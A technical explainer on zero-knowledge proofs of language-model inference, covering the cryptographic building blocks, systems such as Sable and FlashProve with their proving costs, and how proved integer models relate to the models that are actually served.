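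The claims about the weights still need checking, so the prover uses a polynomial commitment. The commitment fixes a polynomial in advance and later lets the prover show the polynomial's value at any point. To show that B(4, 3) = 16, the prover can fold the table. It first combines the two rows with the factors 1 − 4 and 4 to get −3 × (5, 6) + 4 × (7, 8) = (13, 14). It then combines these two numbers with the factors 1 − 3 and 3 to get −2 × 13 + 3 × 14 = 16.

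The verifier can't see the prover do the folding, so it checks a random sample of positions. In Sable, the prover uses each column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points as there are weights, which produces a list twice as long as the column. The root of a Merkle tree over these longer lists is part of the commitment. The prover folds the longer lists too, and commits to shorter lists along the way. The verifier opens 153 random positions and checks that the lists are consistent there. If a prover swapped in other weights, more than half of the longer list would change, so the sample would almost certainly expose the swap. The verifier therefore never needs the full set of weights. It has to open more values for a larger model, because it opens the sampled positions in every column, but these are still only a small fraction of the weights.

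Other polynomial commitments use elliptic curves. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) uses one with short opening proofs, but it needs a setup in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and then deletes the number. Anyone who kept the number could forge openings, so a rival would want to know who ran the setup. Sable's commitment uses only hashes and has no such secret.

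When a hash supplies the random points, each one depends on everything before it, so the prover has to work through the layers in order. In Sanjaya and colleagues' method, the prover first commits to the values that pass from each part of the model to the next, then proves several parts at the same time. Each pair of neighbouring parts shares a commitment, so a dishonest prover can't finish one part with certain values and begin the next with different ones.

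### Lookup tables

Softmax uses exponentials, normalization uses square roots, and activation functions are nonlinear in ways that take many equations to describe. Most recent systems handle these functions with lookup arguments. The two parties fix a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table.

To compute a softmax over the scores 2 and 1, the prover subtracts each score from the largest, which gives differences of 0 and 1. It then looks up e^(−d) for each difference d in Sable's table, which stores exponentials in units of 1/1,024. The entries are 1,024 and 377, and dividing each by their total, 1,401, gives the correct probabilities, about 73% and 27%. The table contains no negative differences, so the prover can't claim that a smaller score is the largest. It must also show that the number it claims is the largest is one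 of the actual scores.

Normalization rescales a list of numbers according to the sum of their squares. A table of inverse square roots for every possible sum would be huge, so Sable writes the sum as a power of 4 times a number between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, plus a small remainder. A million, for example, is 4² × 62,500. The square root of 4² is 4, so the table only needs to cover the numbers between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, which takes 49,152 entries. For SiLU, an activation function that turns x into x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the table has 32,769 entries.

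Searching the table once for every pair would take the verifier too long. A method called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, checks all the lookups together. If the prover looked up the values a₁, …, a_N, and m(v) is the number of times it used table entry v, then

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v).

The left side has a term for each lookup, and the right side has a term for each table entry. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4, 1 and 4. At Z = 10, the left side is 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/6 = 4/9, and the right side is 1/9 + 2/6 + 0/1 = 4/9. If one of the looked-up values had been 5, the two sides would be different functions of Z and agree at only a few points. The prover must commit to the looked-up values and the counts before it learns Z, and sumcheck can then prove both sums. A pair (x, y) enters the formula as the single number x + βy, where β is also random,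 so a correct x with a wrong y fails too.

### Equations that hold only in the field

Rounding can let a dishonest prover cheat, because an equation can be true modulo p but false for ordinary integers. Suppose p = 101 and the model has to divide 53 by 8 and round down. This can be written as 53 = 8q + s, with a remainder s between 0 and 7. The correct solution is q = 6 and s = 5, but q = 95 and s = 0 also satisfy the equation modulo 101, since 8 × 95 = 760 = 7 × 101 + 53. The prover could then pass 95 to the next layer instead of 6 and compute every later step correctly from that wrong value.

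A range check fixes this problem. If the proof also shows that q lies between 0 and 11, then 8q + s is at most 95, so it can't reach 101 and wrap around. The field equation is then equivalent to the integer equation, and q has to be 6. The check is a lookup in a table of allowed values.

Range checks are necessary however large the prime is, because 53 can be divided by 8 modulo any odd prime. But a larger prime leaves more room for large intermediate values, and Solberg notes that two earlier systems for language models use fields large enough to fit any such value. In Sable, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of p, so Solberg worked out a bound for every equation.

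Omitting one of these bounds can be serious. Before Solberg added a bound on one kind of shift, a random search found false values that satisfied the equations. In another test, a forged rounding step changed every token that a small model generated. Sable rejects this forgery, but Solberg reports that it would have satisfied a simpler version of the equation.

LogUp has a similar weakness. If a prover looks up the same wrong value a exactly p times, the left side gains p/(Z − a), which is 0 in the field, so the check doesn't detect the error. A prover can do this in practice because a text of 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

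### Long prompts

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. It is divided into units called heads. For every token, each head computes a score for that token and each one before it, and a softmax turns these scores into weights for an average. A text of n tokens therefore has n(n + 1)/2 scores per head. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 heads each, so 4,096 tokens produce about 21 billion scores and 16,384 tokens produce about 344 billion. Making the text 4 times longer produces about 16 times as many scores, but only 4 times as much work in the other layers.

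Attention scores are matrix products, so sumcheck can handle them without a commitment to each one. But the prover has to look up each score's exponential in a table and commit to it separately. Solberg estimates that attention makes up about half of the proving work at 16,384 tokens. A 160,000-token transcript would have about 95 times as many scores, so tests with short questions are much easier to prove than agent tasks. Some newer models restrict attention in most of their layers to recent tokens, which would remove most of the extra work.

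### Choosing tokens and experts

The last layer outputs a score for each token, so the proof must also show that the software chose the right one. Greedy decoding chooses the token with the highest score, so that score minus any other must not be negative. Sable proves this with one range check for each of the 152,064 entries in Qwen2.5's vocabulary. If scores tie, it chooses the token that comes first in the vocabulary.

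To sample tokens at random, Sable derives a number between 0 and 1 for each token from a hash that includes a value supplied by the verifier. If two tokens have probabilities of 73% and 27%, a number below 0.73 selects the first and a higher one selects the second. The prover shows that the number fell in the chosen token's interval. The proof also covers the stopping rule, since a developer could otherwise cut off an answer just before a mistake.

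Some systems prove only part of this. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, Anthropic's FlashProve checks one greedy token per proof by default. It can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. It doesn't check random token choice, and it accepts a shortened reply as complete. For a capability claim, the scoring rule would have to make up for these gaps, for instance by allowing only questions with one-token answers.

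In a mixture-of-experts model, the proof must also cover the router. Qwen3-30B-A3B's router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token in every layer. Sable's prover marks the chosen experts and gives the lowest score among them. Range checks show that no unmarked expert scored higher than that, and summing the marks shows that there are exactly eight.

### Masking

The protocol described so far leaks information about the weights. In the sumcheck example, the prover sent 11 + 4z, whose value at 0 is the sum of the first row of B. The final value, 15, gives another equation that the weights must satisfy. A verifier who collects enough such equations can solve for the weights.

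Solberg calculated how many Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights. Each proof opens 153 places in the stretched list of weights, and anyone who has half of that list can recover all the weights. A verifier would have enough after about 19,000 proofs, or 38 benchmarks of 500 questions if each question needs one proof. Solberg therefore recommends the current version of Sable only for open models.

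To hide the round messages, the prover commits to a random polynomial g with total G, and the verifier then picks a random number ρ. They run sumcheck on h + ρg, whose total should be H + ρG. The messages now look random, but a false H still fails the check.

The values at the end need their own mask. Suppose two weights are 5 and 7, so their polynomial is 5 + 2x. The prover picks a random R and commits to 5 + 2x + R·x(1 − x). The extra term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, so the weights stay the same. At x = 4, the polynomial equals 13 − 12R. Modulo 101, this is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the verifier learns nothing from it.

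One random number can hide only one such value. If the prover opened the same polynomial at a second point, the verifier could combine the two results to eliminate R and get an equation for the weights alone. The mask therefore needs enough random numbers for every opening. Sanjaya and colleagues split a model into consecutive parts, and because two proofs open each shared commitment, the researchers enlarge its mask to cover both openings. FlashProve's commitment to the weights has the same kind of limit, which Solberg gives as 688,127 batches of requests. A developer who expects to prove many scores has to plan for this limit, because a new commitment would need evidence that it contains the same model.

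Benno and colleagues instead hide the messages by having the prover send only a commitment to each one. The prover then proves that the hidden messages would have passed the verifier's checks. For this proof, it adds a random multiple of a made-up solution to the real one and works with the mixture, which reveals nothing about the real values.

### General compilers and specialized protocols

A developer can use a general compiler or a protocol designed for language models. The compilers EZKL and ZKML (which shares its name with the field) translate a model into a circuit for Halo2. Halo2 is a general proof system that represents a computation as a grid of numbers with equations between the cells. These compilers work for many kinds of model without a new protocol for each.

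Because of this generality, proofs for large models require a lot of computation. In a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B, one matrix multiplication with 4,096 tokens and a 5,120 × 5,120 table of weights consists of 107 billion small multiplications, and a circuit that spells them out must include every one. A sumcheck designed for matrices adds only on the order of 47 million operations to the multiplication itself, which the prover has to do anyway to get the answer. Benno and colleagues quote an estimate that even GKR, in its general form, makes a prover many times slower than the plain multiplication, while a dedicated protocol adds a fraction of a percent.

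Benno and colleagues also criticize how EZKL handles other functions. Its lookup tables have to fit in the grid, so they cover only small ranges of values. Benno and colleagues are developing a competing system, but this limit follows from the design of the grid. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues complain more broadly that earlier systems either did not support language models or were very inefficient.

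Specialized systems save work in different ways. zkLLM (2024) combined sumcheck for the matrix products with lookups and a separate protocol for attention, and handled models of up to 13 billion weights. zkGPT merges the computations of many model layers into a single circuit layer, which shortens the chain of claims. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) introduced ZK-DeepSeek, which uses proofs that check other proofs so that the final proof stays the same size however large the model is. Jolt Atlas falls between compilers and specialized systems, since it reads standard model files but proves the computation with lookups and sumcheck.

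A proof can be slow even when its matrix products are quick to prove. In Sable, almost all of the prover's time goes into commitments, lookups and the equations for rounding, which take up very little of an ordinary forward pass. A faster way to prove matrix multiplication would therefore save little time, but designing the model to need fewer lookups could save a lot.

Specialized protocols also need new parts when model designs change. To move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Solberg had to add equations for an extra normalization step and for the router and experts, each with its own bounds. In the router, one intermediate number must not exceed 14. If the limit were 15, a dishonest prover could give an expert a false score, and the proof would still pass.

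## Estimating the cost for a large model

Between 2024 and November 2026, the size of the largest language model with a published proof grew from 13 billion weights to 400 billion. The newest systems need roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing to prove a forward pass as to run it. That is low enough for a test made of short questions. Long agent tasks need far more computing per token, and no existing system has proved a text as long as those tasks involve.

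### From 13 billion weights to 400 billion

zkLLM, the 2024 system for models of up to 13 billion weights, took under 15 minutes per run according to Solberg, and Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, gives its hardware as an Nvidia A100. A year later, zkGPT proved GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither zkGPT nor zkLLM proved a complete answer, because zkGPT covers a single token and zkLLM covers only certain components, such as softmax. If this is right, zkLLM's 15 minutes understates the time for a full proof. The DeepProve system covers every token of a reply by checking the finished text instead of encoding the token-by-token generation. It proves about 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2 and 86 with Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Spreading the work over several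 machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute but doesn't reduce the total work.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving speed | Proof size | Checking time | Zero-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | One A100 | Under 15 minutes per run | Short | – | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 32-thread processor | 22 s per run | – | – | Yes |
| DeepProve (June 2026) | Gemma 3 | – | 1.4 tokens/s | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes |
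| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (17 billion active) | One H100 | 111 tokens/s | 18.78 MB per 1,024 tokens | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 tokens/s | 141 MB per 4,096 tokens | 19 s | No |

Larger models need more work per token, so the speeds in the table aren't directly comparable. Solberg adjusted for this and found that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token. Some of the gain comes from using smaller numbers. zkLLM and zkGPT use field elements of about 255 bits, while FlashProve's 64-bit elements and Sable's 31-bit elements each fit into one machine word. Newer chips also helped, and Sable leaves out the masking that would hide the weights.

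FlashProve and Sable produce larger proofs than systems built on elliptic curves, such as Wang's NanoZK. A complete NanoZK proof for a 12-layer model would take up only about 83 kilobytes. But proving a single layer took 94 seconds on one processor when the layer described each token with 128 numbers, and at 256 numbers the full layer no longer fitted in 64 GB of memory. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers and uses 5,120 numbers per token.

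A start-up called Attestable announced results in August 2026 that would put it slightly ahead of Sable on a model of similar size, Gemma 4 31B. On one H100, it reported 53 tokens a second for a single text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. It said its proofs were 4.6 to 8.3 MB and took less than a second to check. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the IT company noze, objects that Attestable's technical post neither names the proof system nor analyses its soundness. As of 12 August, outsiders also had no code to repeat the measurements. Attestable calls the results alpha, and a competitor has little reason to rely on them until it publishes the system.

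### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve as open-source software on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Companies use this type of model widely, but research on proofs for language models had largely neglected it (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM*).

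The developer first commits to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes, happens once per model, and produces a 6.5 MB file for verifiers to download. The model then answers requests as usual, and the prover later processes the finished texts in batches. The prover computes only with the active weights, so its work per token is closer to that of a 17-billion-weight model. It loads the weights from main memory one layer at a time, so it needs only a single H100 with 80 GB of GPU memory, plus about 290 GB of main memory.

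The speed depends heavily on batch size. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17.4 tokens a second for one request of 1,024 tokens and 111 for a batch of 24 requests. One request therefore takes 59 seconds and a batch of 24 takes 221. These times fit a fixed time of about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. The fixed part is presumably work on the weights, which is the same for any amount of text. A batch of 64 reached only 123 tokens a second and was unreliable on an 80 GB card, so larger batches offer little further gain on this hardware.

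Each request gets its own 18.78 MB proof. A verifier can check it without a graphics processor or the weights. The check takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and about 21 seconds with one.

The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's post as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve needs about a minute for a single request of that length, or 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens in a full batch.

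The system has several limits that matter for a capability claim:

- A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, including both the prompt and the answer. That is roughly 750 English words.
- The proof covers an integer model made from a 4-bit version of Maverick, which sometimes chooses different tokens from the original. Yoon and colleagues found that imitating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, so an integer model is hard to avoid.
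- By default, each proof checks only one greedy token, and no setting checks random choice.

Checking one token per proof makes long answers slow to prove. Under the default rule, a developer would need 500 windows to prove a 500-token answer, each one token longer than the one before. At 111 tokens a second, this would take about 77 minutes if every window were full. The looser rule for stored replies requires only one window.

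The commitment allows at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24. A developer who proves requests one at a time uses a whole batch for each, which lowers the limit to 688,127 requests.

Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". It has published computer-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but the prover is still a prototype.

### The price of a multiple-choice exam

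FlashProve's default rule suits multiple-choice questions well, because the answer is a single letter. MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, has 14,042 such questions. If each question fills one window, the exam comes to 14.4 million tokens, and the costs are as follows.

- Proving takes 14.4 million ÷ 111 ≈ 129,000 seconds, or about 36 hours on one H100.
- The proofs take up 14,042 × 18.78 MB ≈ 264 GB.
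- Checking takes 14,042 × 17 seconds, or about 66 hours on one machine that checks one proof at a time.

At $2.50 an hour for the H100, the proving would cost about $90. Solberg's cost figures for Sable, which runs on a different chip, imply roughly the same hourly price. Running the exam without proofs would take less than half an hour of H100 time. The developer could divide the proving among 36 chips and finish in an hour.

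The verifier can eliminate most of its 66 hours by checking a separate proof on each thread. At 21 seconds per proof, 24 threads would finish in about 3.4 hours if they don't slow one another down. The 264 GB is a bigger problem, especially if many readers want to check the result. A single proof that covers all the others would solve this. Solberg has built the first component of such a system for Sable, but the rest doesn't exist yet.

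These are only estimates, since nobody has proved a model's score on this exam. According to Solberg, Anthropic has not run any task benchmark on FlashProve's integer model. The prompt format would also have to be short. Many versions of MMLU put five worked examples before each question, and these wouldn't fit into 1,024 tokens for subjects with long reading passages. Since MMLU has been public for years, a serious claim would need new questions, but a new exam of the same size would cost the same to prove.

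### Sable and longer texts

Sable handles texts up to 16 times as long as FlashProve's. With Qwen2.5-32B, it proves a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Solberg puts the overhead at 41 to 50 times. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, so a developer that keeps its weights secret can't use it as it stands. Solberg plans to add zero-knowledge layers, which would raise the cost.

Sable gains less than FlashProve from a mixture of experts. Sable takes 121.8 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens for Qwen3-32B, which uses all its weights for each token. The similar-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, but this cuts the time by less than a third, to 84.7 seconds. One likely reason is that the skipped work is mostly matrix multiplication, which takes up little of Sable's proving time. Per active weight and token, FlashProve is 6 to 11 times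 faster than Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, although it proves shorter texts.

The measurements also show how the cost grows with length. Four separate texts of 4,096 tokens take 253 seconds, while one text of 16,384 tokens takes 398. The number of tokens is the same, so the extra 145 seconds must come from attention. Suppose the proving time consists of a fixed part, a part proportional to the number of tokens n, and a part proportional to n². The three measurements for Qwen2.5-32B then give

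T(n) ≈ 39 + 0.0101n + 7.2 × 10⁻⁷n² seconds.

At 16,384 tokens, the last term is 193 seconds. This is 49% of the total, which agrees with Solberg's own estimate of about half.

### The price of an agent test

An agent that repairs software or searches the web can easily read and write a million tokens in one task, so a test of 500 such tasks would involve 500 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed of 111 tokens a second, proving them would take about 1,250 H100-hours, 35 times as long as the multiple-choice exam, and cost about $3,100 at $2.50 an hour.

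This figure is far too low because it is based on separate 1,024-token texts, whereas in a real transcript the last token can depend on the first. A single text of a million tokens has nearly 1,000 times as many attention scores as the same tokens split into 1,024-token texts, and a proof has to cover every score.

The formula for Sable gives a rough estimate of 203 hours for a million tokens, with attention accounting for nearly 99% of that because of the n² term. Scaling up the 4,096-token time in proportion would give only 6.3 hours. The whole test would take about 101,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $250,000. A large AI company could pay that for an important claim, but not for every test of every model.

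The estimate extrapolates the formula to a text 61 times as long as the longest that Solberg measured, so it could be very inaccurate. Sable's arithmetic allows for just over a million tokens, but nobody has tried to produce a proof for a text that long. The proving time also depends on how the agent manages its memory. If it divides the million tokens into ten separate contexts of 100,000, the formula gives 23 hours per task instead of 203. A verifier could also reduce the total time by accepting proofs for only a random sample of the tasks.

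### What the overhead is measured against

The overhead is the proving time divided by the time an ordinary run takes, so a slow ordinary run makes a proof system look better. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Per graphics processor, proving took about 72 times as long as running the model in vLLM, or about 94 times as long at the heaviest vLLM load Anthropic tested. These ratios imply that each H100 running vLLM handled between 8,000 and 10,500 tokens a second.

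That baseline is demanding and useful because it is close to what a developer would otherwise pay. But vLLM ran an 8-bit floating-point version of the model, while FlashProve proved an integer version with 4-bit weights. The ratio also assumes a full batch. For a single request, the overhead against the same baseline is 460 to 600 times.

Solberg instead timed Sable against its own program for running the integer model. Both sides then do the same calculation, so the ratio shows how much time the proof adds. However, a developer who could serve the original model faster would face a larger overhead than 41 to 50. Solberg's program handled roughly 2,000 tokens a second with 32 billion weights. Anthropic's baseline did at least about twice as much work per second on each chip, measured in active weights times tokens. Against a server that fast, Sable's overhead would be around 90. This estimate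 is only approximate because the chips differ, but it fits Solberg's finding that FlashProve takes about as long per active weight and token as Sable does on models without experts. Sable's lower ratio is therefore poor evidence that its proofs are faster than FlashProve's.

Other published ratios are even harder to compare. *The Cost of Intelligence* (2026) describes the overhead for a small neural network as on the order of 1,000 times, but noze calculated a ratio of 75 from the paper's own timings of 0.008 seconds to run the network and 0.6 seconds to prove it. noze argues that readers should compare the model, hardware, text length and batch size behind each figure, and ask for software that lets them repeat the measurement. FlashProve and Sable both provide such software. For someone planning a benchmark proof, GPU-hours per question are more useful than any ratio because they don't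 depend on how fast the ordinary run was.

The overhead does not include the time needed to check the proof. At 8,000 tokens a second, one of those H100s runs a 1,024-token request in about an eighth of a second, while checking its proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread. Someone with the weights and the hardware could rerun the model faster than they could check the proof, but outsiders have neither, so the proof is still useful to them.

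### The distance to frontier models

Size is probably the easiest gap to close. Mistral Large 4, with a trillion weights and 49 billion active, has about 2.5 times as many weights as Maverick and uses three times as many per token. If FlashProve's running times grew in proportion, it would prove about 37 tokens a second, and the commitment would take about an hour and a half. The multiple-choice exam would take around 108 H100-hours. Developers can't count on coarser rounding to bring this down, because when Yoon and colleagues measured proofs at different levels of precision, using fewer bits didn't reduce the proving time in proportion.

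Text length is a bigger problem. Gemma 4 31B can read texts of 256,000 tokens, which is 16 times the limit Attestable gives for its prover and 250 times FlashProve's window.

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer even a short question. The developer often keeps this text secret, but the proof has to cover it because the answer depends on it. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each question, the formula for Sable gives 212 seconds each, or about 830 GPU-hours for the 14,042 questions.

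Keeping the reasoning secret also requires proving a different statement. In Sable, the verifier must receive the whole text, including any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's question). Solberg points out that a proof with a hidden prefix would prove something else. A developer could in principle commit to the hidden tokens and prove that the model read and wrote them, but the proof would also have to show that they contain nothing forbidden, such as an answer supplied by a person.

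Tool use also adds to the length, because everything a tool returns becomes part of the text the model reads. If an agent opens a 20,000-token web page to find one line, the prover has to process the entire page.

Finally, the leading companies don't publish the architectures of their closed models. The verifier needs to know which equations to check, and in current systems these reveal the number of layers, their width, the number of experts and the type of attention. A developer could hide some of this by padding the model with unused layers and experts, but this would add proving work. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assembles proofs from reusable operations that don't depend on one architecture. This could save engineering work when a developer changes the design, but the verifier would presumably still need to know how the operations fit together. A company that regards its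 architecture as a trade secret would have to decide how much to disclose before anyone could check a proof.

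## Matching the proved model to the one in use

The systems in the previous section prove results about an integer model, but developers normally serve the native model, which uses floating-point numbers and sometimes chooses different tokens. Developers can close this gap by serving a model whose arithmetic a proof can reproduce exactly, or by leaving the service as it is and proving that its rounding errors stayed within stated limits.

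### Why floating-point results vary

Rounding can make the total of a floating-point sum depend on the order of the additions. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right, it rounds the first sum, 257, to 256. The second addition also gives 257, which it rounds to 256 again. If it adds the two ones first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such differences much smaller but doesn't remove them.

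A forward pass contains billions of additions, and the chip does many of them at once. Their order depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. The software picks a kernel partly by the size of the matrices, which depends on the batch size. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one the model chooses, and so the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that online services can give different answers to the same question even when the model always chooses the highest-scoring token.

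Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran common serving software without special settings, keeping the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips the same. Repeated runs agreed in every bit, even on different cards of the same type. Changing the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference as long as their number stayed the same. The one exception was a kernel for compressed models in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

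### What the integer model loses

Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the 16-bit native versions. The table includes perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so higher perplexity means worse prediction. GSM8K is a test of school math word problems.

| Model | Same greedy token | Rise in perplexity | MMLU, native and integer | GSM8K, native and integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
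| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2%, 81.8% | 88.6%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 6.6% | 81.8%, 80.4% | 93.9%, 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 1.9% | 79.6%, 78.0% | 92.7%, 91.4% |

The integer models lose at most 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K. Ordinary 8-bit versions, which companies already serve, lose less. Solberg tested two 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which chose the same token as the 16-bit model at 94% to 96% of positions and lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU.

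FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model chose different greedy tokens at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. The figure for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B is 13.7%, but the two systems use different models, so these figures don't show which system rounds better.

About a third of Sable's loss on Qwen2.5-32B comes from the queries and keys, the numbers from which the model computes its attention scores. Sable stores them in 8 bits. Using 12 bits would reduce the rise in perplexity from 8.3% to 5.1%, but Solberg estimates that proving would take 30% longer for a text of 4,096 tokens and 68% longer for 16,384. Extra precision for the weights may add much less proving time. When Yoon and colleagues proved the smallest GPT-2 model, the proof took 104.5 seconds with 16-bit weights and 102.7 seconds with 8-bit weights.

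Some improvements add no work to the proof. On the two Qwen3 models, Solberg divided the existing precision differently between queries and keys, which removed 23% and 53% of the loss in prediction.

### A proved score and a proved reply

The loss of accuracy is a minor problem for a claim about a score, because the developer runs the integer model on the test and proves that model's score. The proved score is correct whatever the native model would have scored. A loss of 1.4 points is also smaller than the 3.5-point margin of error on a 500-question test.

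The loss lowers scores, though, and whether that matters depends on the claim. A developer who wants to show that a model is good at mathematics will slightly understate its ability, which is harmless to readers. But if the developer claims that a model is too weak to help with something dangerous, the score should be far enough below the limit to allow for the native model being a little more capable than the proof suggests.

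A claim about a served reply is much harder to support with an integer model, because the proof has to match every token of the text the customer already received from the native model. If each token matched independently with probability 86.3%, a 20-token answer would match in full only about 5% of the time. Tokens probably match more often where the next word is obvious, but a long answer will almost always differ somewhere.

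Models with similar scores can also behave very differently. Of 1,319 GSM8K problems, the native Qwen3-32B solved 54 that the integer version missed, and the integer version solved 31 that the native one missed, so their scores differed by only 1.7 points. The integer version also began 527 of its answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the native model.

A proved score doesn't show which model customers are using. The developer could also commit to the native weights and prove that a fixed conversion program turned them into the integer weights. This would tie the score to a particular native model, but customers would still have no evidence that the service runs it.

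### Serving a repeatable model

The most direct solution is to serve the integer model itself. Solberg wrote a server for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and timed it on one graphics card with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 512. With a single request, it generated 27.5 tokens a second, slightly more than an ordinary 8-bit server's 25.3. With 32 requests at once, it generated tokens at 79% of the 8-bit server's speed and took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts. Over the whole job, it produced 213 tokens a second, compared with the 8-bit server's 366, so a developer would need about 1.7 times as many cards for the same work. The integer model was slightly faster than a 16-bit server, which produced 196 tokens a second on the same card.

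These slowdowns are small compared with the computing time the proofs take, and some come from a new server that processes only two prompts at a time. The loss of accuracy may be a bigger obstacle for a company that competes on quality. Such a company could offer the integer model as a separate product for customers who want proofs, but then the proofs would cover only that product.

A developer can instead keep floating-point arithmetic and make it repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which Cankaya estimates cuts throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the similar kernels used in its V4 models. Cankaya proposes leaving the kernels unchanged and recording the batch size, one whole number per forward pass. The other conditions stay the same while the service runs, so a checker who knows them and the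 batch size can repeat the calculation exactly. The checker doesn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, and tested it on Qwen3 4B.

If the arithmetic is repeatable, a checker who has the weights can verify an output by running the model again. Some checks of training also rely on repeatable arithmetic. Even with it, a zero-knowledge proof would take a lot of computation, because the prover would have to express every floating-point rounding as equations.

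### Proving that the rounding errors were small

A proof can also allow for rounding errors instead of reproducing them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that does this in four steps. Song is an independent researcher, and the system is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve despite the name.

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the native weights, the hidden instructions, the rule for choosing tokens and a rounding contract. The contract limits the error that each type of operation may make.
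2. The native model answers requests as usual, while added software records the inputs and outputs of its operations.
3. After each reply, the developer commits to this record, and a hash then picks a random sample of operations and generated tokens.
4. For each sampled operation, the prover computes a reference result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output lies within the contract's limit. It also shows that the sampled tokens followed the rule.

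If the recorded inputs of an addition were 256, 1 and 1 and the error limit was 2, a recorded output of either 256 or 258 would pass. Errors don't build up from one check to the next, because each check starts from the recorded inputs of its own operation. Checking a whole layer at once wouldn't work. When Song calculated a safe error limit for entire layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, the typical limit was about 10⁸⁷ times as large as the change the layer makes, so any output would have passed.

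Song tested the contract on honest runs of two small models. All 392,928 recorded blocks stayed within the contract's error limits, although the largest error reached 99.4% of its limit. But with the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the chip kept some partial sums in 16 bits, and errors reached 31 times the limit on one model and 39 times on the other. A developer would have to change that setting or write a looser contract, so existing services may need some adjustment.

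The system was good at detecting the usual ways of saving money. When Song secretly replaced Qwen3-0.6B with a different small model, operations making up 82% of the computation broke the contract. When the weights were rounded to 4 or 8 bits, the figure was 68%. Both figures rise to 100% under a stricter rule that also counts operations that depend on a bad result.

The prototype is slow. With the full sample, a proof for a 152-token text took 65 minutes on a consumer graphics card, even though the model, Qwen3-0.6B, is small. FlashProve proves a complete 1,024-token request for a far larger model in about a minute, but on a stronger chip. A later version of Song's prototype uses a smaller sample and takes about seven and a half minutes, but the argument that this version hides the weights is unfinished.

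### What the sample can miss

Song's guarantee covers replies in which bad operations make up at least a fraction σ of the computation, or in which at least a fraction ρ of the tokens break the rule for choosing them. Both thresholds are 0.5 by default. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, the probability that k random checks all miss it is at most (1 − σ)ᵏ, which is 2⁻¹⁰⁵ for σ = 0.5 and k = 105. A developer who retries 2⁶⁴ times in private would then succeed with probability at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system makes 105 checks in each of three groups, two for operations and one for tokens, or 315 in total. Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving.

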